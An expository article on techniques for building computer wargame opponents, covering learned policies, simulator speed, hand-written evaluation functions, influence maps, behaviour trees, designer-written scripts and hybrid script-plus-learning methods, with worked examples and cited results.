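The Battle for Wesnoth Wiki's *WhyWritingAWesnothAIIsHard* compares writing an AI for *Wesnoth*, a fantasy wargame on hexes, to writing a chess program for boards of any size and shape, with impassable squares in the middle and pieces that other players have invented. A typical *Wesnoth* map has 600 hexes, each with one of 16 types of terrain, which allows 16^600, or about 10^722, maps. As with action spaces, this count overstates the difficulty, because a great many of these maps would play alike.

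A learned policy fails on a new map when it has *overfitted*, meaning it has learned features of its training scenarios that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose the town in the small wargame is always in the same hex during training. "Move towards the town" and "move towards the centre of the map" may then earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour either rule. If the next scenario puts the town in a corner, a program that learned the second rule will send its units to the centre instead of the town.

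Planning adapts better because the program works out the consequences of its orders each time it plans. The forward model already contains the new terrain and units. If Blue's orders change from taking the town to protecting a bridge, the programmer can change the test for victory, and the search will look for ways to protect the bridge. This works less well if the search relies on a learned evaluation function, because that function still scores positions by how much they help Blue take the town.

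Goodman and colleagues concluded in 2020 that deep reinforcement learning is "not suitable for completely unseen scenarios", and that any substantial change would require more training. They expected changing objectives to remain a research problem for some time, but they saw ways to reduce the problem. OpenAI had developed a technique it called *surgery* to continue training its Dota 2 program after the game changed, instead of starting again. Other researchers had trained programs on a stream of randomly generated levels, which gave the programs less to memorise.

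### Results on unseen maps

The most impressive result since then is the Generals.io agent. The game generates a new map every time, with mountains on a random fifth of the cells, 9 to 11 neutral castles that produce troops for whoever captures them, and different starting positions. The agent beat the best human players on maps that neither side had seen. A learned policy without search can therefore handle new terrain very well, if it has trained on enough maps from the same generator. However, the rules, starting forces and objective never changed.

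*Equilibrium Policy Generalization* (2025) tested policies on ten maps they had not trained on, against opponents trained on those maps. In the game, pursuers try to catch an evader on a network of locations. The maps included the Scotland Yard board and the streets around the Eiffel Tower and the Sydney Opera House. Pursuers that had not trained on a map always caught the evaders that had. Pursuers trained on the Sydney map caught the evader that had not trained there 77% of the time, but on three of the ten maps, such an evader was always caught. These are strong results for unseen maps, though a chase has far fewer units and simpler choices than a wargame.

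Other recent evidence is weaker or less direct:

- *World Models for Policy Refinement in StarCraft II* (2026) trained a model to predict how a game will develop, which a program could use as a forward model. Its predictions carried over to some extent to an unseen map, but the test used only five games.
- *Multi-Task Learning for Heterogeneous Prediction from Video Game State with Transfer Learning* (2026) found that training on other maps first improved predictions on a new one. That training also used much more data, so the variety of maps may not be the reason.
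- *SAGA* (2026) tested a language-model agent that writes down strategic lessons after each game. On four different maps, it built more cities and a larger army in its fifth game than in its first. This measures growth, not wins against a strong opponent.

Goodman and colleagues' verdict was therefore too pessimistic about new maps. Researchers have tested new forces and objectives much less. Palma and colleagues came closest, with a random scenario that moved the victory hexes as well as the terrain. The network's input includes those hexes and each unit's strengths, so the network can pursue an objective in a new place, and a new type of unit can be entered as a new set of numbers. But they trained and tested it only with infantry and armour, and the goal was always to hold the victory hexes. None of these experiments changed the objective halfway through a game, as can happen in a professional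 wargame.

Training on varied scenarios could extend this approach to forces and objectives too. Someone has to supply those scenarios, and the program has to play many games in them.

### Simulator speed

Self-play can take a huge number of games, such as the 163 million that Ataraxos needed. Whether a program can play that many depends largely on the simulator's speed, which varies enormously from one simulator to another.

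The table shows how long it would take to play a million games. For Generals.io, the times are based on the speeds that Straka and colleagues measured and games of 730 turns. Those speeds are for random moves, so they don't include the time a network would take to choose its moves. The row for StarCraft II uses the rate that *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* gives for small battles. The last two rows are for a single copy of a three-hour game like *Command*.

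| Simulator | Games per second | Time for a million games |
|---|---|---|
| Generals.io, new simulator on one graphics processor | 59,000 | 17 seconds |
| Generals.io, new simulator on 64 processor threads | 940 | 18 minutes |
| Generals.io, older simulator on 64 processor threads | 12 | 23 hours |
| StarCraft II battles on 35 processors | 0.15 | 78 days |
| Three-hour game at 10,000 times real time | 0.93 | 12.5 days |
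| Three-hour game in real time | 0.00009 | 342 years |

Straka and colleagues made their Generals.io simulator 78 times faster on the same hardware by rewriting it, and about 60 times faster again by moving it to a graphics processor. Generals.io is easier to speed up than most wargames because its combat is simple subtraction. The StarCraft II experiments needed over 40 million training steps at 8 million steps a day, so a single run took five days.

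Money can make up for a slow simulator. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 program on 45-minute games that ran at about half normal speed, using 51,000 processors for ten months. Goodman and colleagues estimate that a single training run of AlphaZero cost more than $250,000, while Ataraxos cost less than $8,000.

Professional simulators are slow partly because people want detail. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that some of this detail, such as the layout of a cockpit, helps people recognise the real world and may be irrelevant to a program. Developers can leave it out of a simulator built to train programs, but they can't safely leave out everything that is slow to compute. For example, if a simplified radar model ignores terrain, a program will learn that hiding behind hills is useless.

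One way to look for such errors is to train in a fast simulator and test in a detailed one. *Scalable Semantic Non-Markovian Simulation Proxy for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) did this with AFSIM, a detailed air-warfare simulator that the US Department of Defense uses for analysis and mission planning. The researchers built the same scenario in AFSIM, StarCraft II and a fast stand-in called PyReason. They trained agents in PyReason, then ran each policy 500 times in all three and compared the outcomes. With this method, the detailed simulator has to run hundreds of games instead of millions.

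The US Air Force wants its detailed simulations to run much faster, and has asked companies for tools that could run at up to 10,000 times real time with tens of thousands of separate units and other objects, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force aiming to turbocharge wargaming with AI* (2025). According to slides on *WarMatrix*, the Air Force's new wargaming system, a traditional wargame takes 12 to 18 months, and computing speed is among the barriers to doing better. The Air Force reports that participants in the system's first use completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time.

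Ten thousand times real time is a target, not a measured speed. If a simulator reached it, one copy could run 1,800 three-hour games, enough to estimate the risk to the carrier, in about half an hour. Running 163 million such games, the number Ataraxos played, would still take one copy more than five years, or 100 copies about three weeks.

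## Hand-written evaluation functions and rules

The makers of early computer wargames could not have trained a program on millions of games. *Eastern Front (1941)*, Chris Crawford's wargame of the German invasion of Russia, came out in 1981 for Atari home computers with 16 kilobytes of memory. Surry (2023), who rewrote the game for web browsers, reports in *Atari Eastern Front 1941* that the whole game, including graphics, fitted into 12 kilobytes. All its knowledge of good play had to come from Crawford. Most commercial wargames since then have used the same method, in which someone who knows the game decides what matters and writes it into the program as a formula, a set of rules or a plan for one scenario.

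### Scoring a position

A hand-written evaluation function is usually a weighted sum of features. One for Blue in the small wargame might be

score = Blue strength − Red strength + 30 if Blue holds the town − 2 × hexes from the nearest Blue unit to the town

Each weight is the programmer's judgement about the game. Here, the town is worth 30 points of strength and each hex of progress towards it is worth 2. The program tries out different orders in the forward model, scores the resulting positions, and plays the orders with the highest score.

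Suppose each unit has a strength of 100 and Blue's nearest unit is three hexes from the town. Blue can hold back or assault. In the first turn of an assault, Blue loses 60 points of strength, Red loses 40, and Blue gets next to the town. The town falls on the second turn without further losses.

| Plan | Score after one turn | Score after two turns |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 600 − 400 − 6 = 194 | 194 |
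| Assault | 540 − 360 − 2 = 178 | 540 − 360 + 30 = 210 |

A program that looks two turns ahead attacks, but one that looks only one turn ahead holds back, faces the same choice on the next turn, and so never attacks.

Looking further ahead takes a lot of computation, so the programmer may prefer to change a weight. Raising the bonus for the town doesn't help, because Blue doesn't hold the town after one turn under either plan, but raising the weight on distance can make the program attack. With a weight of *w*, holding back scores 200 − 3*w* and assaulting scores 180 − *w*, so the program attacks if *w* is above 10. At 12, the scores are 164 and 168.

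But the new weight makes the program play badly in a scenario where Red has dug in and Blue can't take the town yet. A Blue unit that moves next to the town loses 20 points of strength per turn and does no damage. With the old weight, the program correctly keeps the unit back, because holding scores 194 and advancing scores 178. With the new weight, it sends the unit forward, because advancing scores 580 − 400 − 12 = 168 and holding scores 164. On the next turn, staying scores 148 and withdrawing two hexes scores 144, so the unit stays and keeps losing strength.

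In both scenarios, Blue gives up a net 20 points to get two hexes closer. No weight on distance can make the program attack in one and wait in the other, because the formula scores the two choices the same. The programmer has to add another feature, such as the odds of a successful attack on the town next turn, and decide how much weight to give it relative to the others.

Comparing features is hard even for the person who designed the game. Crawford (1984), in *The Art of Computer Game Design*, asks what a position on a road is worth if one on a hilltop is worth 15 points. Answering requires long familiarity with the game, which nobody has while it is unfinished, so he relied on general experience and many experiments.

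The developers of *Battle for Wesnoth* ran into the same problem in a real game. Its combat routine rates every possible attack and carries out the best one if it rates above zero. One developer tried comparing the rating with the side's "caution" setting. A developer warned others in a source code comment (Chernyi's *ca.cpp*, 2009) not to try this again, because the AI "became extremely reluctant to attack anything". A player complained of the opposite fault in a forum thread, *Questions and Ideas for AI*, saying that the program would put units in poor terrain at a bad time of day rather than miss a chance to attack. Another comment in *ca.cpp* notes that a colleague had changed a ratio in the test for whether a village is too dangerous, and asks whether the change was an improvement.

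Crude formulas can still produce reasonable play in Wesnoth because, according to The Battle for Wesnoth Wiki, a slightly wrong move is rarely a disaster. Larger games divide the evaluation into parts. The campaign AI described in Davidson and Cakmak's *How AI can deliver entertainment in Total War* has separate analysers for military strength, income, available units and much else.

### Influence maps

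The formula above gives one number for the whole position. An *influence map* gives a number to every hex, by adding up the effects of nearby units. In several of his wargames, Crawford calculated the danger at each place as

danger = sum of (strength of enemy unit ÷ distance to it)

and safety in the same way from friendly units. Suppose a Blue unit has two Red units of strength 100 at distances of 2 and 4 hexes. The danger is 50 + 25 = 75. Two other Blue units of the same strength are 1 and 5 hexes away, so the safety is 100 + 20 = 120. Since safety is greater than danger, the unit acts boldly and moves towards the hexes where danger most exceeds safety. If its neighbour had been 4 hexes away instead of 1, safety would have been only 45, and the unit would have pulled back. Units therefore tend to advance together and retreat when isolated, although the program contains no explicit rule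 about teamwork.

For 100 hexes and ten units, this takes at most 1,000 divisions, which a computer from 1981 could manage between turns. But straight-line distance ignores terrain, so a Red unit on the far side of a lake counts as much as one the same distance away across open ground. Wesnoth avoids this by working out where enemy units can move. When a leader travels towards a goal, it stops at the furthest hex it can reach on its route where the enemy's estimated power is less than the leader's hit points times a risk limit. By default, the limit is 1 minus the caution setting. With 40 hit points and a caution of 0.25, the leader stops only where that power is below 30.

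For Eastern Front, Crawford needed a different map-based measure because the Russians had to hold a continuous line. In an earlier version of the game, the program traced the line from end to end and sent reinforcements to any holes. Crawford's history of the project, *Atari Eastern Front 1941*, explains that this would no longer work because the new game's line was so ragged that some holes would be wider than the pieces of line between them. He instead had the program examine a section five squares wide around each Russian unit. Neighbouring sections overlap, so the results form a moving average that smooths out the gaps.

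### Coordinating units on a small computer

A good score for each hex doesn't stop six units from heading for the same one. Crawford first had units move in sequence, each avoiding those that had already moved, and got traffic jams. His 1984 book recommends planning all the moves before making any:

1. The program copies the current positions of its units into a table of planned positions.
2. Each unit in turn picks its best move, given the planned positions of the others, and enters its own new position in the table.
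3. The program repeats this for all units until the plans stop changing, or for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The units then move.

In the small wargame, one round compares 114 options and ten rounds compare 1,140, out of 47 million joint actions. But because this method changes only one unit's move at a time, it tends to miss attacks that need several units to move up together, as does a search that orders one unit at a time.

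Eastern Front also starts with a rough plan and refines it in rounds until the player presses the START key, so a player could weaken the program's play by moving quickly. In the Dadgum interview *Chris Crawford*, Crawford said that every second the player spent planning gave the computer another million processor cycles for its own move. McMahon (1982), in a review titled *Eastern Front (1941)*, called the program a worthy opponent and told readers that it would play better the longer they took.

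### Rules, state machines and behaviour trees

The simplest rules choose a target directly, for example "fire at the nearest enemy". Crawford found that rules based on a single fact made a program easy to predict. He preferred rules that weighed range, cover, facing and nearby support, such as "find the enemy unit that is both most threatening and most vulnerable, and fire if we are more likely to destroy it than to be destroyed". Such a rule is also an evaluation function, but it scores targets instead of positions.

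A *state machine* gives a unit a few postures, called states, with a routine for each and conditions for switching between them. In *Legionnaire*, Crawford's game of Roman battles, the barbarians had three states: run for safety, approach the enemy, and attack. A barbarian in the approach state would rate a charge as safe and go ahead. On contact it switched to the attack state, whose routine rated the attack as unsafe, so it switched to running away. Players watched barbarians charge and flee without ever fighting. Each routine was reasonable, but they used different standards of safety. Crawford eventually merged the three routines into one.

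The number of possible transitions grows quickly with the number of states. Three states have up to 3 × 2 = 6 transitions, while ten have up to 90, and any of these can go wrong in the same way.

A *behaviour tree* replaces the transitions with an order of priority. A simple one for a Red unit in the small wargame could have four branches:

1. If the town is empty and the unit can reach it, move there.
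2. Otherwise, if the unit can attack at odds of 3 to 1 or better, attack.
3. Otherwise, if danger is greater than safety, move to the safest hex in reach.
4. Otherwise, stay put.

The program starts at the top every time and takes the first branch that applies. A *selector* tries branches in order, and a *sequence* is a chain of tests and actions that must all succeed. Either can contain other selectors and sequences, so "attack" might itself be a selector with several kinds of attack as its branches. To add a behaviour, the programmer only has to decide where it goes in the order, though the wrong place can cause bad play.

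Wesnoth's default AI uses a similar order of priority. The Battle for Wesnoth Wiki's *RCA AI* gives a list of possible actions with mostly fixed scores, including these:

| Action | Score |
|---|---|
| Retreat injured units | 192,000 or 95,000 |
| Recruit new units | 180,000 |
| Attack an enemy in range | 100,000 |
| Move to a place that heals | 80,000 |
| Capture a village | 60,000 |
| Move towards a distant target | 20,000 |

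The program carries out the highest-scoring possible action, then goes through the list again until nothing is left to do. Because it rechecks the list after every action, it can respond to die rolls during its own turn. It chooses among distant targets using a separate set of values, which by default are 3 for an enemy leader and 1 for a village. It will travel twice as far for a target worth twice as much.

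Because the order is fixed, the program takes any attack it rates above zero before it captures a village, even if the village would be worth more. The order was worse before version 1.15.3, when the retreat action's score of 40,000 made the program consider attacking with a unit in grave danger before it considered saving that unit. Since that version, retreating can come before attacking.

The AI in *Unity of Command*, a 2012 wargame of the Eastern Front, compares its options by payoff instead. Its developer, Ante Turudić, described the method to Richardson (2013). The developers watched how they responded to typical situations in the game and programmed the AI to respond in the same way. The AI repeatedly searches the map for these situations, estimates the payoff of the response to each, and carries out the best one. With about ten pairs of situation and response, its play was boring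 and predictable. With more than 15, one response began to create openings for another, and the AI produced combinations that the developers had not planned.

But the program considers only the current map and remembers nothing from earlier turns, so it can't move a unit to a destination several turns away. Turudić therefore had it play only the defence, since an attacker needs goals that span several turns. He also noticed that the program's mistakes were harder to see in defence. A badly judged counterattack made it look aggressive, and weaker players often failed to punish it, whereas similar errors in an attack would have lost the game. Eastern Front's AI also defends, and Surry reports that it does not play the German side well. Praise for a defensive AI is therefore weak evidence of how well its methods would work in attack.

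### Orders written by the scenario's designer

A program that can't plan several turns ahead can still follow a plan a person has written. The most elaborate early system for this was WarRoom, which the Australian company Strategic Studies Group built for its 1992 remake of *Carriers at War*, a game of aircraft-carrier battles in the Pacific. Whiley explains in *Design Notes for Carriers at War* that the company stopped looking for rules that would work in every scenario and left the decisions to each scenario's creator.

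The designer writes a set of cards for each task force. Each card contains orders, such as where to search, how fast to sail and which targets to ignore. It can also have a probability of being chosen. In the Coral Sea scenario, the Japanese invasion fleet used to sail a fixed route at a known time. With WarRoom, it could start days late or zigzag, while the carriers could sail ahead of it, escort it closely or dash to another part of the map. If a task force chooses among three cards at each of four points in the game, a player can meet 3^4 = 81 different plans, though the designer may have to write only 12 cards.

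*Computer Gaming World* praised the computer opponent in 1992 but judged a human still better, and in 1994 it described the program as one of the best AIs in all of gaming. These are reviewers' impressions rather than measured win rates, but they are notable because the program did little planning of its own. Markowitz (1993), in *COMP CAW Const. Kit review*, thought the cards came close to letting people who can't program create an intelligent opponent, though the manual for doing so ran to 336 pages.

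Random cards make a program less predictable, but they don't necessarily make it harder to beat, because the probabilities have to be right. In the earlier game of the two passes, giving Red's two cards equal probabilities would let Blue average 1 instead of 2/3. Few designers can calculate the correct probabilities for a whole naval campaign.

Cards can also react to the enemy. A player designing an island scenario for *Battlefront*, a later land game from the same company, asked how to make a Japanese reserve counterattack on whichever side of the island the US Marines landed. In the thread *Question Regarding AI programming*, Whiley suggested marking the hexes on both beaches as the main line of resistance and ordering the reserve to attack as soon as the enemy occupied one. The designer can also set the number of lost hexes at which the card fails and the program picks another, which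 might order a retreat to a last position. The cards then work as a state machine in which each state is a plan for a whole formation.

In Unity of Command, the designer places hints on the map to correct an AI that otherwise plays by itself. Some hints mark important railways and bridges. Others send units to positions that will be useful on a later turn, which the AI cannot work out alone. A third group makes the AI follow history, for example by keeping Soviet units north of the river Don even when crossing it might be the better move. Turudić warned designers against using too many hints, because each one ties up units that the AI may need for its main defence.

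Writing orders for one scenario is often much easier than writing rules for all of them. The Battle for Wesnoth Wiki's *Micro AIs*, which describes ready-made behaviours for scenario authors, states that making these behaviours work in every possible setting is not feasible, but that adapting one to a particular scenario is often quite simple. However, the designer has to anticipate what the player will do, because if the Marines land somewhere that no card covers, the reserve stays where it is.

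### Extra forces, extra income and sight through the fog

When a program plays badly, a designer can give it advantages instead of improving it. In *Tanktics* (1976), his first computer game, Crawford gave the computer twice as many tanks as the player. He also removed U-shaped lakes from the map, after a long attempt to write a better routine for tanks that kept driving to the shore, backing up and returning to it.

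Doubling a force can turn an attack at odds of 3 to 2 into one at 3 to 1. On the combat table described earlier, this raises the chance of hurting the defender from 1/6 to 1/2, even if the program chooses its attacks no better than before.

By 1984 Crawford had written three wargames with what he called "artificial smarts", and he judged that all of them still needed at least twice the player's forces to challenge the player. In 1982, *Computer Gaming World* advised Tanktics players who had started to win often to handicap themselves with worse tanks. In *Chris Crawford on Game Design*, Crawford nevertheless remembers Tanktics as the state of the art in 1979, and thinks it sold about 10,000 copies.

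Changing the rules can have a similar effect. When Crawford first played a complete version of Eastern Front in May 1981, he found it dull, and "the Russians played a very stupid game". Among other changes, he gave every unit a *zone of control*, an area around it that enemy units can't pass through at full speed. Small gaps in the Russian line then mattered much less, so the program no longer had to be good at closing them. He also spent weeks adjusting when and where Russian reinforcements appeared. A good player could come close to victory in December before a large block of them arrived.

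In games where players buy units, extra income is a slower version of the same advantage. Suppose all units have the same price and a program loses 13 for every 10 it destroys. If it earns 30% more than the player, it can buy 13 units for every 10 the player buys, which keeps the armies level. Designers can adjust the extra income in small steps, so it makes a convenient difficulty setting. But it works only if the game lasts long enough for the extra units to affect the result.

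Letting the AI see through the fog of war removes a problem that is otherwise very hard. The game has to store every unit's position, so the programmer can let the AI read them, and the AI then doesn't need to scout or estimate where hidden units are. This also makes the human player's concealment useless, since an ambush can't surprise an AI that can read its position. Not every developer accepts this. One library of functions for writing Battle for Wesnoth AIs uses, by default, only what a player on that side would see, according to its comments.

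Handicaps make it hard to judge a program's skill from its results. A program that wins half its games with twice the player's forces may lose nearly all of them with equal forces. Reviews and sales rarely distinguish skill from the effect of a handicap, because a player at home mostly cares whether the game is close.

### Why designers accept a predictable opponent

Whiley regarded predictability as the main fault of most wargame AIs, because players know what to expect after a few games. In a letter to the magazine that published his design notes, a reader complained that games with predictable opponents now sat unused. Crawford wanted his programs to play reasonably but be impossible to predict. Yet hand-written rules tend to produce the same response to the same situation, which some designers consider useful.

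Hand-written rules make testing easier. If a unit drives into a lake, the programmer can replay the same position, find the rule responsible and check that the fix works. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan on the stealth game *Thief* call reproducibility vital for both testing and design. They also list the ability to configure and override the AI as a goal, which matters to a scenario designer who needs a particular unit to hold a particular bridge.

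Predictability can also be part of the fun. The slides describe the ideal opponent in *Thief* as "interestingly predictable", because players need to understand what the guards are doing to plan around them. This applies less to wargames, where the opponent is supposed to be a rival commander, but a player still learns more from a defence that fell for a feint than from one that moved at random. A historical scenario may even require a known mistake, as with the Soviet units that stay behind the Don.

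The other reason is money. John Tiller, who designed or helped design more than 80 computer wargames, told Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Flare Path* that a developer could spend a lifetime on AI and never finish. He was particularly proud of the computer opponent in his game about Midway, which he developed with John Rushing of the University of Alabama in Huntsville. But he could justify much of his work on AI only because the US Air Force funded it as research that "otherwise wouldn't have a payoff in the commercial world". The Air Force also used the results. In ten years, more than 20,000 of its lieutenants and captains played his *Modern Air Power* against the computer in exercises.

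## Scripts and expert-chosen moves inside search and learning

The programs in the previous section choose their moves directly from hand-written rules. Rules can also suggest a few sensible orders for each unit, from which a search or a trained network then chooses. Black and Darken wrote in 2024 that military planners generally have to use intuition and rules of thumb early on to limit the search problem, but that their intuition can fail on very complex problems. Programs that combine human knowledge with search or learning face the same trade-off.

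### Choosing among scripts

A *script* here is a function that takes the game state and one unit, and returns an order for that unit. Suppose each Blue unit in the small wargame has three scripts: advance on the town by the shortest route, attack whichever enemy in reach offers the best odds, or stay put. A program that picks a script for each of the six units has 3^6 = 729 joint actions to consider, instead of 47,045,881. The number is often smaller, because two scripts can give the same order.

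Narrowing the options like this is called *action abstraction*. If Red also has three scripts per unit, there are 729 × 81 = 59,049 pairs of orders. Ignoring dice and hidden units, minimax at a million positions per second can score all of them in 0.06 seconds and look two turns ahead in about an hour. With the full action space, searching one turn took 71 days.

The scripts can be quite crude. *Portfolio Search and Optimization for General Strategy Game-Playing* (2021) presents a set of simple scripts, called a *portfolio*, as an alternative to a single complex rule-based player. In Wesnoth, the rule for when to attack and when to wait caused a lot of trouble. With a portfolio, the programmer doesn't have to write that rule, because the program tries both and compares the results.

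But the program can never play a move that no script suggests, however long it searches. If Red blocks the shortest route and the only way into the town is around a wood, none of the 729 joint actions will get Blue there, and none sends a unit to look behind a hill. A fourth script for scouting would raise the number of joint actions to 4^6 = 4,096, which is still small, but someone has to realise that the script is missing.

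### Portfolio greedy search

Even a portfolio can leave too many combinations. Fifty units with two scripts each have 2^50, or about 10^15. Churchill and Buro (2013), in *Portfolio Greedy Search and Simulation for Large-Scale Combat in StarCraft*, developed a method for battles of this size that has to choose its orders within 40 milliseconds. In the small wargame, it would work like this:

1. Assume that every Red unit follows a default script.
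2. Give all six Blue units the same script and play out the battle in the forward model. Do this for each of the three scripts and keep the best.
3. Choose one script for all Red units in the same way, against Blue's choice.
4. Take the first Blue unit and try each script for it while the other five keep theirs. Keep the best, then move on to the next unit.
5. If there is time, improve Red's scripts one unit at a time, then Blue's again.
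6. Give each Blue unit the order that its script returns.

Steps 2 to 4 take 3 + 3 + 18 = 24 playouts, compared with 729 for trying every combination. Step 2 also helps with coordinated attacks, which a search that orders one unit at a time tends to miss. If Blue can take the town only by moving three units up together, the program can find the attack when it sends all six forward, then use step 4 to hold back the units the attack doesn't need. But if an attack by all six goes badly, the program starts from another script, and sending one unit forward alone will look like a mistake.

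Churchill and Buro used two scripts. One has a unit attack the enemy that deals the most damage relative to its remaining health, unless other units are already about to destroy that enemy. The other has a unit fire and then back away while reloading. Churchill and Buro tested the method, without step 5, against minimax and Monte Carlo tree search in a StarCraft battle simulator. The table gives the method's score in 500 battles between armies that start apart, with a draw counting as half a win.

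| Units per side | Against minimax | Against Monte Carlo tree search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32% | 51% |
| 16 | 85% | 73% |
| 32 | 95% | 89% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% |

Minimax can examine enough real alternatives to win small battles, but not large ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding scripts to search, because the other two programs also tried the scripts' moves first and considered at most 20 joint actions per position. When the armies started mixed together, so that clever movement mattered little, the methods were roughly even. In those battles, with eight units per side, portfolio greedy search scored only 29% against a version of minimax that assumed its enemy would follow the first script, because a program with only two scripts is easy to predict.

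The simulator has no fog of war. Dice would be less of a problem, since the program could repeat each playout 100 times and still need only 2,400 playouts for the small wargame. The accuracy of the forward model matters more. Churchill, Lin and Synnaeve (2017), in *An Analysis of Model-Based Heuristic Search Techniques for StarCraft Combat Scenarios*, ran the method in the real game and found that it beat other techniques only where the simulator matched the game well. Anyone who replaces a slow wargame engine with a fast approximation should expect the same difficulty.

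### Freeing some units from their scripts

In *Asymmetric Action Abstractions for Multi-Unit Control in Adversarial Real-Time Games*, Moraes and Lelis (2017) let a few units use all their legal moves while the rest follow scripts. "Asymmetric" refers to this difference between units, not to a difference between the two sides. In the small wargame, the program would first run portfolio greedy search, then fix the orders of four units and search all 19^2 = 361 pairs of destinations for the other two. It would keep the new orders only if they scored better.

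How often the program wins depends heavily on which units it frees. Moraes and Lelis had it free four units and averaged the results over 20 kinds of StarCraft battle. Against plain portfolio greedy search, it won 92% of battles when it freed the units with the most firepower relative to their remaining health, 86% when it freed random units, and 76% when it freed the units with the least relative firepower.

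Some of this gain could come from the extra search rather than the extra moves, so Moraes and Lelis built a version that ran the same second search using only moves from the scripts. The version with free units beat it in 68% to 91% of battles that included ranged units, but in only 50% to 57% of battles with only melee units. The two scripts evidently covered close combat well enough but left out a lot of useful movement for ranged units.

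Moraes and Lelis also prove that, with perfect play, freeing units from scripts can never make a program worse, because it can always ignore the extra moves. Scripts help only because time is limited, so a wargame program with minutes per turn should be able to free more units than a StarCraft program with 40 milliseconds.

### A learned manager for scripted units

A trained network can also make the choice. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) tested this in Atlatl, a simple combat simulation from the Naval Postgraduate School. Its games are about the size of the small wargame, with a map of 10 by 10 hexes, one or two cities, six or nine units per side and 20 turns for each player.

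Each unit starts with a strength of 100. Blue gains a point for every point of damage it does to Red and loses a point for every point it takes. A unit that falls below 50 leaves the game, and the enemy gets its remaining strength as points. Holding all the cities earns 24 points each time either player finishes a turn. Over a whole game that would come to 960 points, more than destroying nine units would earn.

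In the hybrid program, a learned *manager* directs each group of three Blue units:

1. The manager picks one of 49 target areas, each made up of a hex and the two rings of hexes around it.
2. A script moves the units towards the area and makes them attack any enemy that comes within range on the way.
3. Units that have arrived follow a longer script, a small behaviour tree. They attack a random enemy in range. If there is none, they move according to how close each hex is to enemies and cities, and which side is stronger.
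4. Once all the surviving units have arrived, the manager picks the next area.

Black and Darken compared the hybrid with the longer script controlling every unit by itself, and with a network that learned to order each unit directly. They trained the hybrid and the network five times each, for 10 million steps per run, and each run used its own set of ten random scenarios. The table gives Blue's average score over 100,000 games per run. The script played Red both in training and in these games.

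| Run | Script alone | Network ordering each unit | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −20 | −572 | 692 |
| 2 | −64 | −366 | 671 |
| 3 | 162 | −334 | 580 |
| 4 | −117 | −693 | 13 |
| 5 | 263 | −1,051 | 493 |
| Average as published | −1 | −603 | 490 |

The script's five scores average +45, so the published average is probably a mistake. The hybrid scores far higher whichever average is used. The hybrid's units fight with the same script as Red's, so nearly all of its lead must come from better decisions about where to fight.

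The manager was tested against the same opponent and on the same scenario seeds used in training, so it may have learned to exploit the script's habits in familiar situations. The published margins of error are at most 3.4 points, but they cover repeated games with the same seeds and don't indicate how the hybrid would do in new scenarios or against a person. The hybrid scored only 13 in the fourth run, but the script scored −117 there, so those scenarios seem to have been hard for Blue. The gain of 130 points is still the smallest of the five.

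The −603 result is weak evidence of what pure learning could achieve, because the network was still improving when training stopped, as were the managers. Black and Darken had trained such networks successfully only on maps of up to 5 by 5 hexes, so they didn't expect good results on this one. The training budgets may also have been less equal than they appear. If a step is one decision, a network that orders six units for 20 turns uses up to 120 steps per game, so 10 million steps cover as few as 83,000 games. Two managers that each choose five areas per game use ten steps between them, so the same number of steps would cover a million games.

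The reward may also have held the network back. In the published formulas, any loss of points counts as zero, so a slightly bad result earns the same reward as a disastrous one. This affects the managers too, but their scripts keep them from the worst blunders.

The manager's input includes the strength of both sides' units across the whole map, so Blue never has to guess where Red is. The longer script considers only what is inside the target area, but it does this to keep the units on their task, not to hide information. The experiment therefore shows that scripts can greatly reduce the training needed in a wargame with many units, but it doesn't test whether they help with fog of war.

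### Hand-written commands for a learned player

People can also write the strategic options and let a network control the units. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) does this in MicroRTS with 16 commands in four categories: economy, army composition, military posture and worker use. Taking one command from each category gives 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 plans. A bandit method chooses the plan based on what it has observed of the enemy, and a network trained to follow commands controls the units. Training rewarded the network for good play and pushed it to carry out each command successfully at least 80% of the time.

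Leenders and colleagues compared this program with a network that had the same basic design and amount of training but no commands. Both played 100 games against each of twelve opponents on one map. Against the strongest opponent, commands raised the win rate from 1% to 34%. Against two other strong opponents, it rose from 55% to 97% and from 61% to 93%. The researchers trained each program only once, so part of the difference may be luck.

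Choosing the plan during the game had no measurable benefit. A single fixed plan for each opponent did about as well, so the benefit came from training with commands. Half the command categories had no detectable effect on play. In training, the network passed the success test for the "offence" command 79% of the time, but it had mostly received the command when the test was easy to pass, and the command did not move its army forward. Leenders and colleagues tested the commands' effects by starting games from the same position with different commands, a check that would suit any program meant to follow human orders. The commands for army composition did work. Against one opponent, ordering heavy units instead of light ones from the same position turned eight wins into eight losses.

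Game companies have a practical reason to use machine learning for only part of a game's AI. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) replaced the hand-written routine that positions the goalkeeper in Electronic Arts' football game *EA SPORTS FC 25* with a learned one. The learned version had a 10% higher save ratio, and testers found it more believable. Training at first took two to four days because the game ran slowly. Sestini and colleagues cut this to about 12 hours, so a developer could change the goalkeeper's behaviour overnight and leave the rest of the AI as it was.

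### Expert games, set-ups and playouts

Experts often can't explain their choices as rules, but their recorded games contain those choices. In *imitation learning*, a network trains to predict the order an expert gave in each recorded position. DeepMind started AlphaStar this way. *A Competition Winning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent in microRTS* (Goodfriend, 2024) reports that the records came from the top quarter of human StarCraft II players, and that imitation alone produced agents in the top 16%. Reinforcement learning then took these agents to the game's top rank in 44 days, using 3,072 cores of specialised AI chips and about 50,000 ordinary processor cores.

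Imitation helps most when success needs an unlikely combination of orders. In the earlier attack on the town, three Blue units must each reach one particular hex out of 19. Random play succeeds once in 19^3 = 6,859 tries. If experts make each of the three moves half the time, a network that copies them succeeds once in eight tries, so reinforcement learning has successes to learn from at the start.

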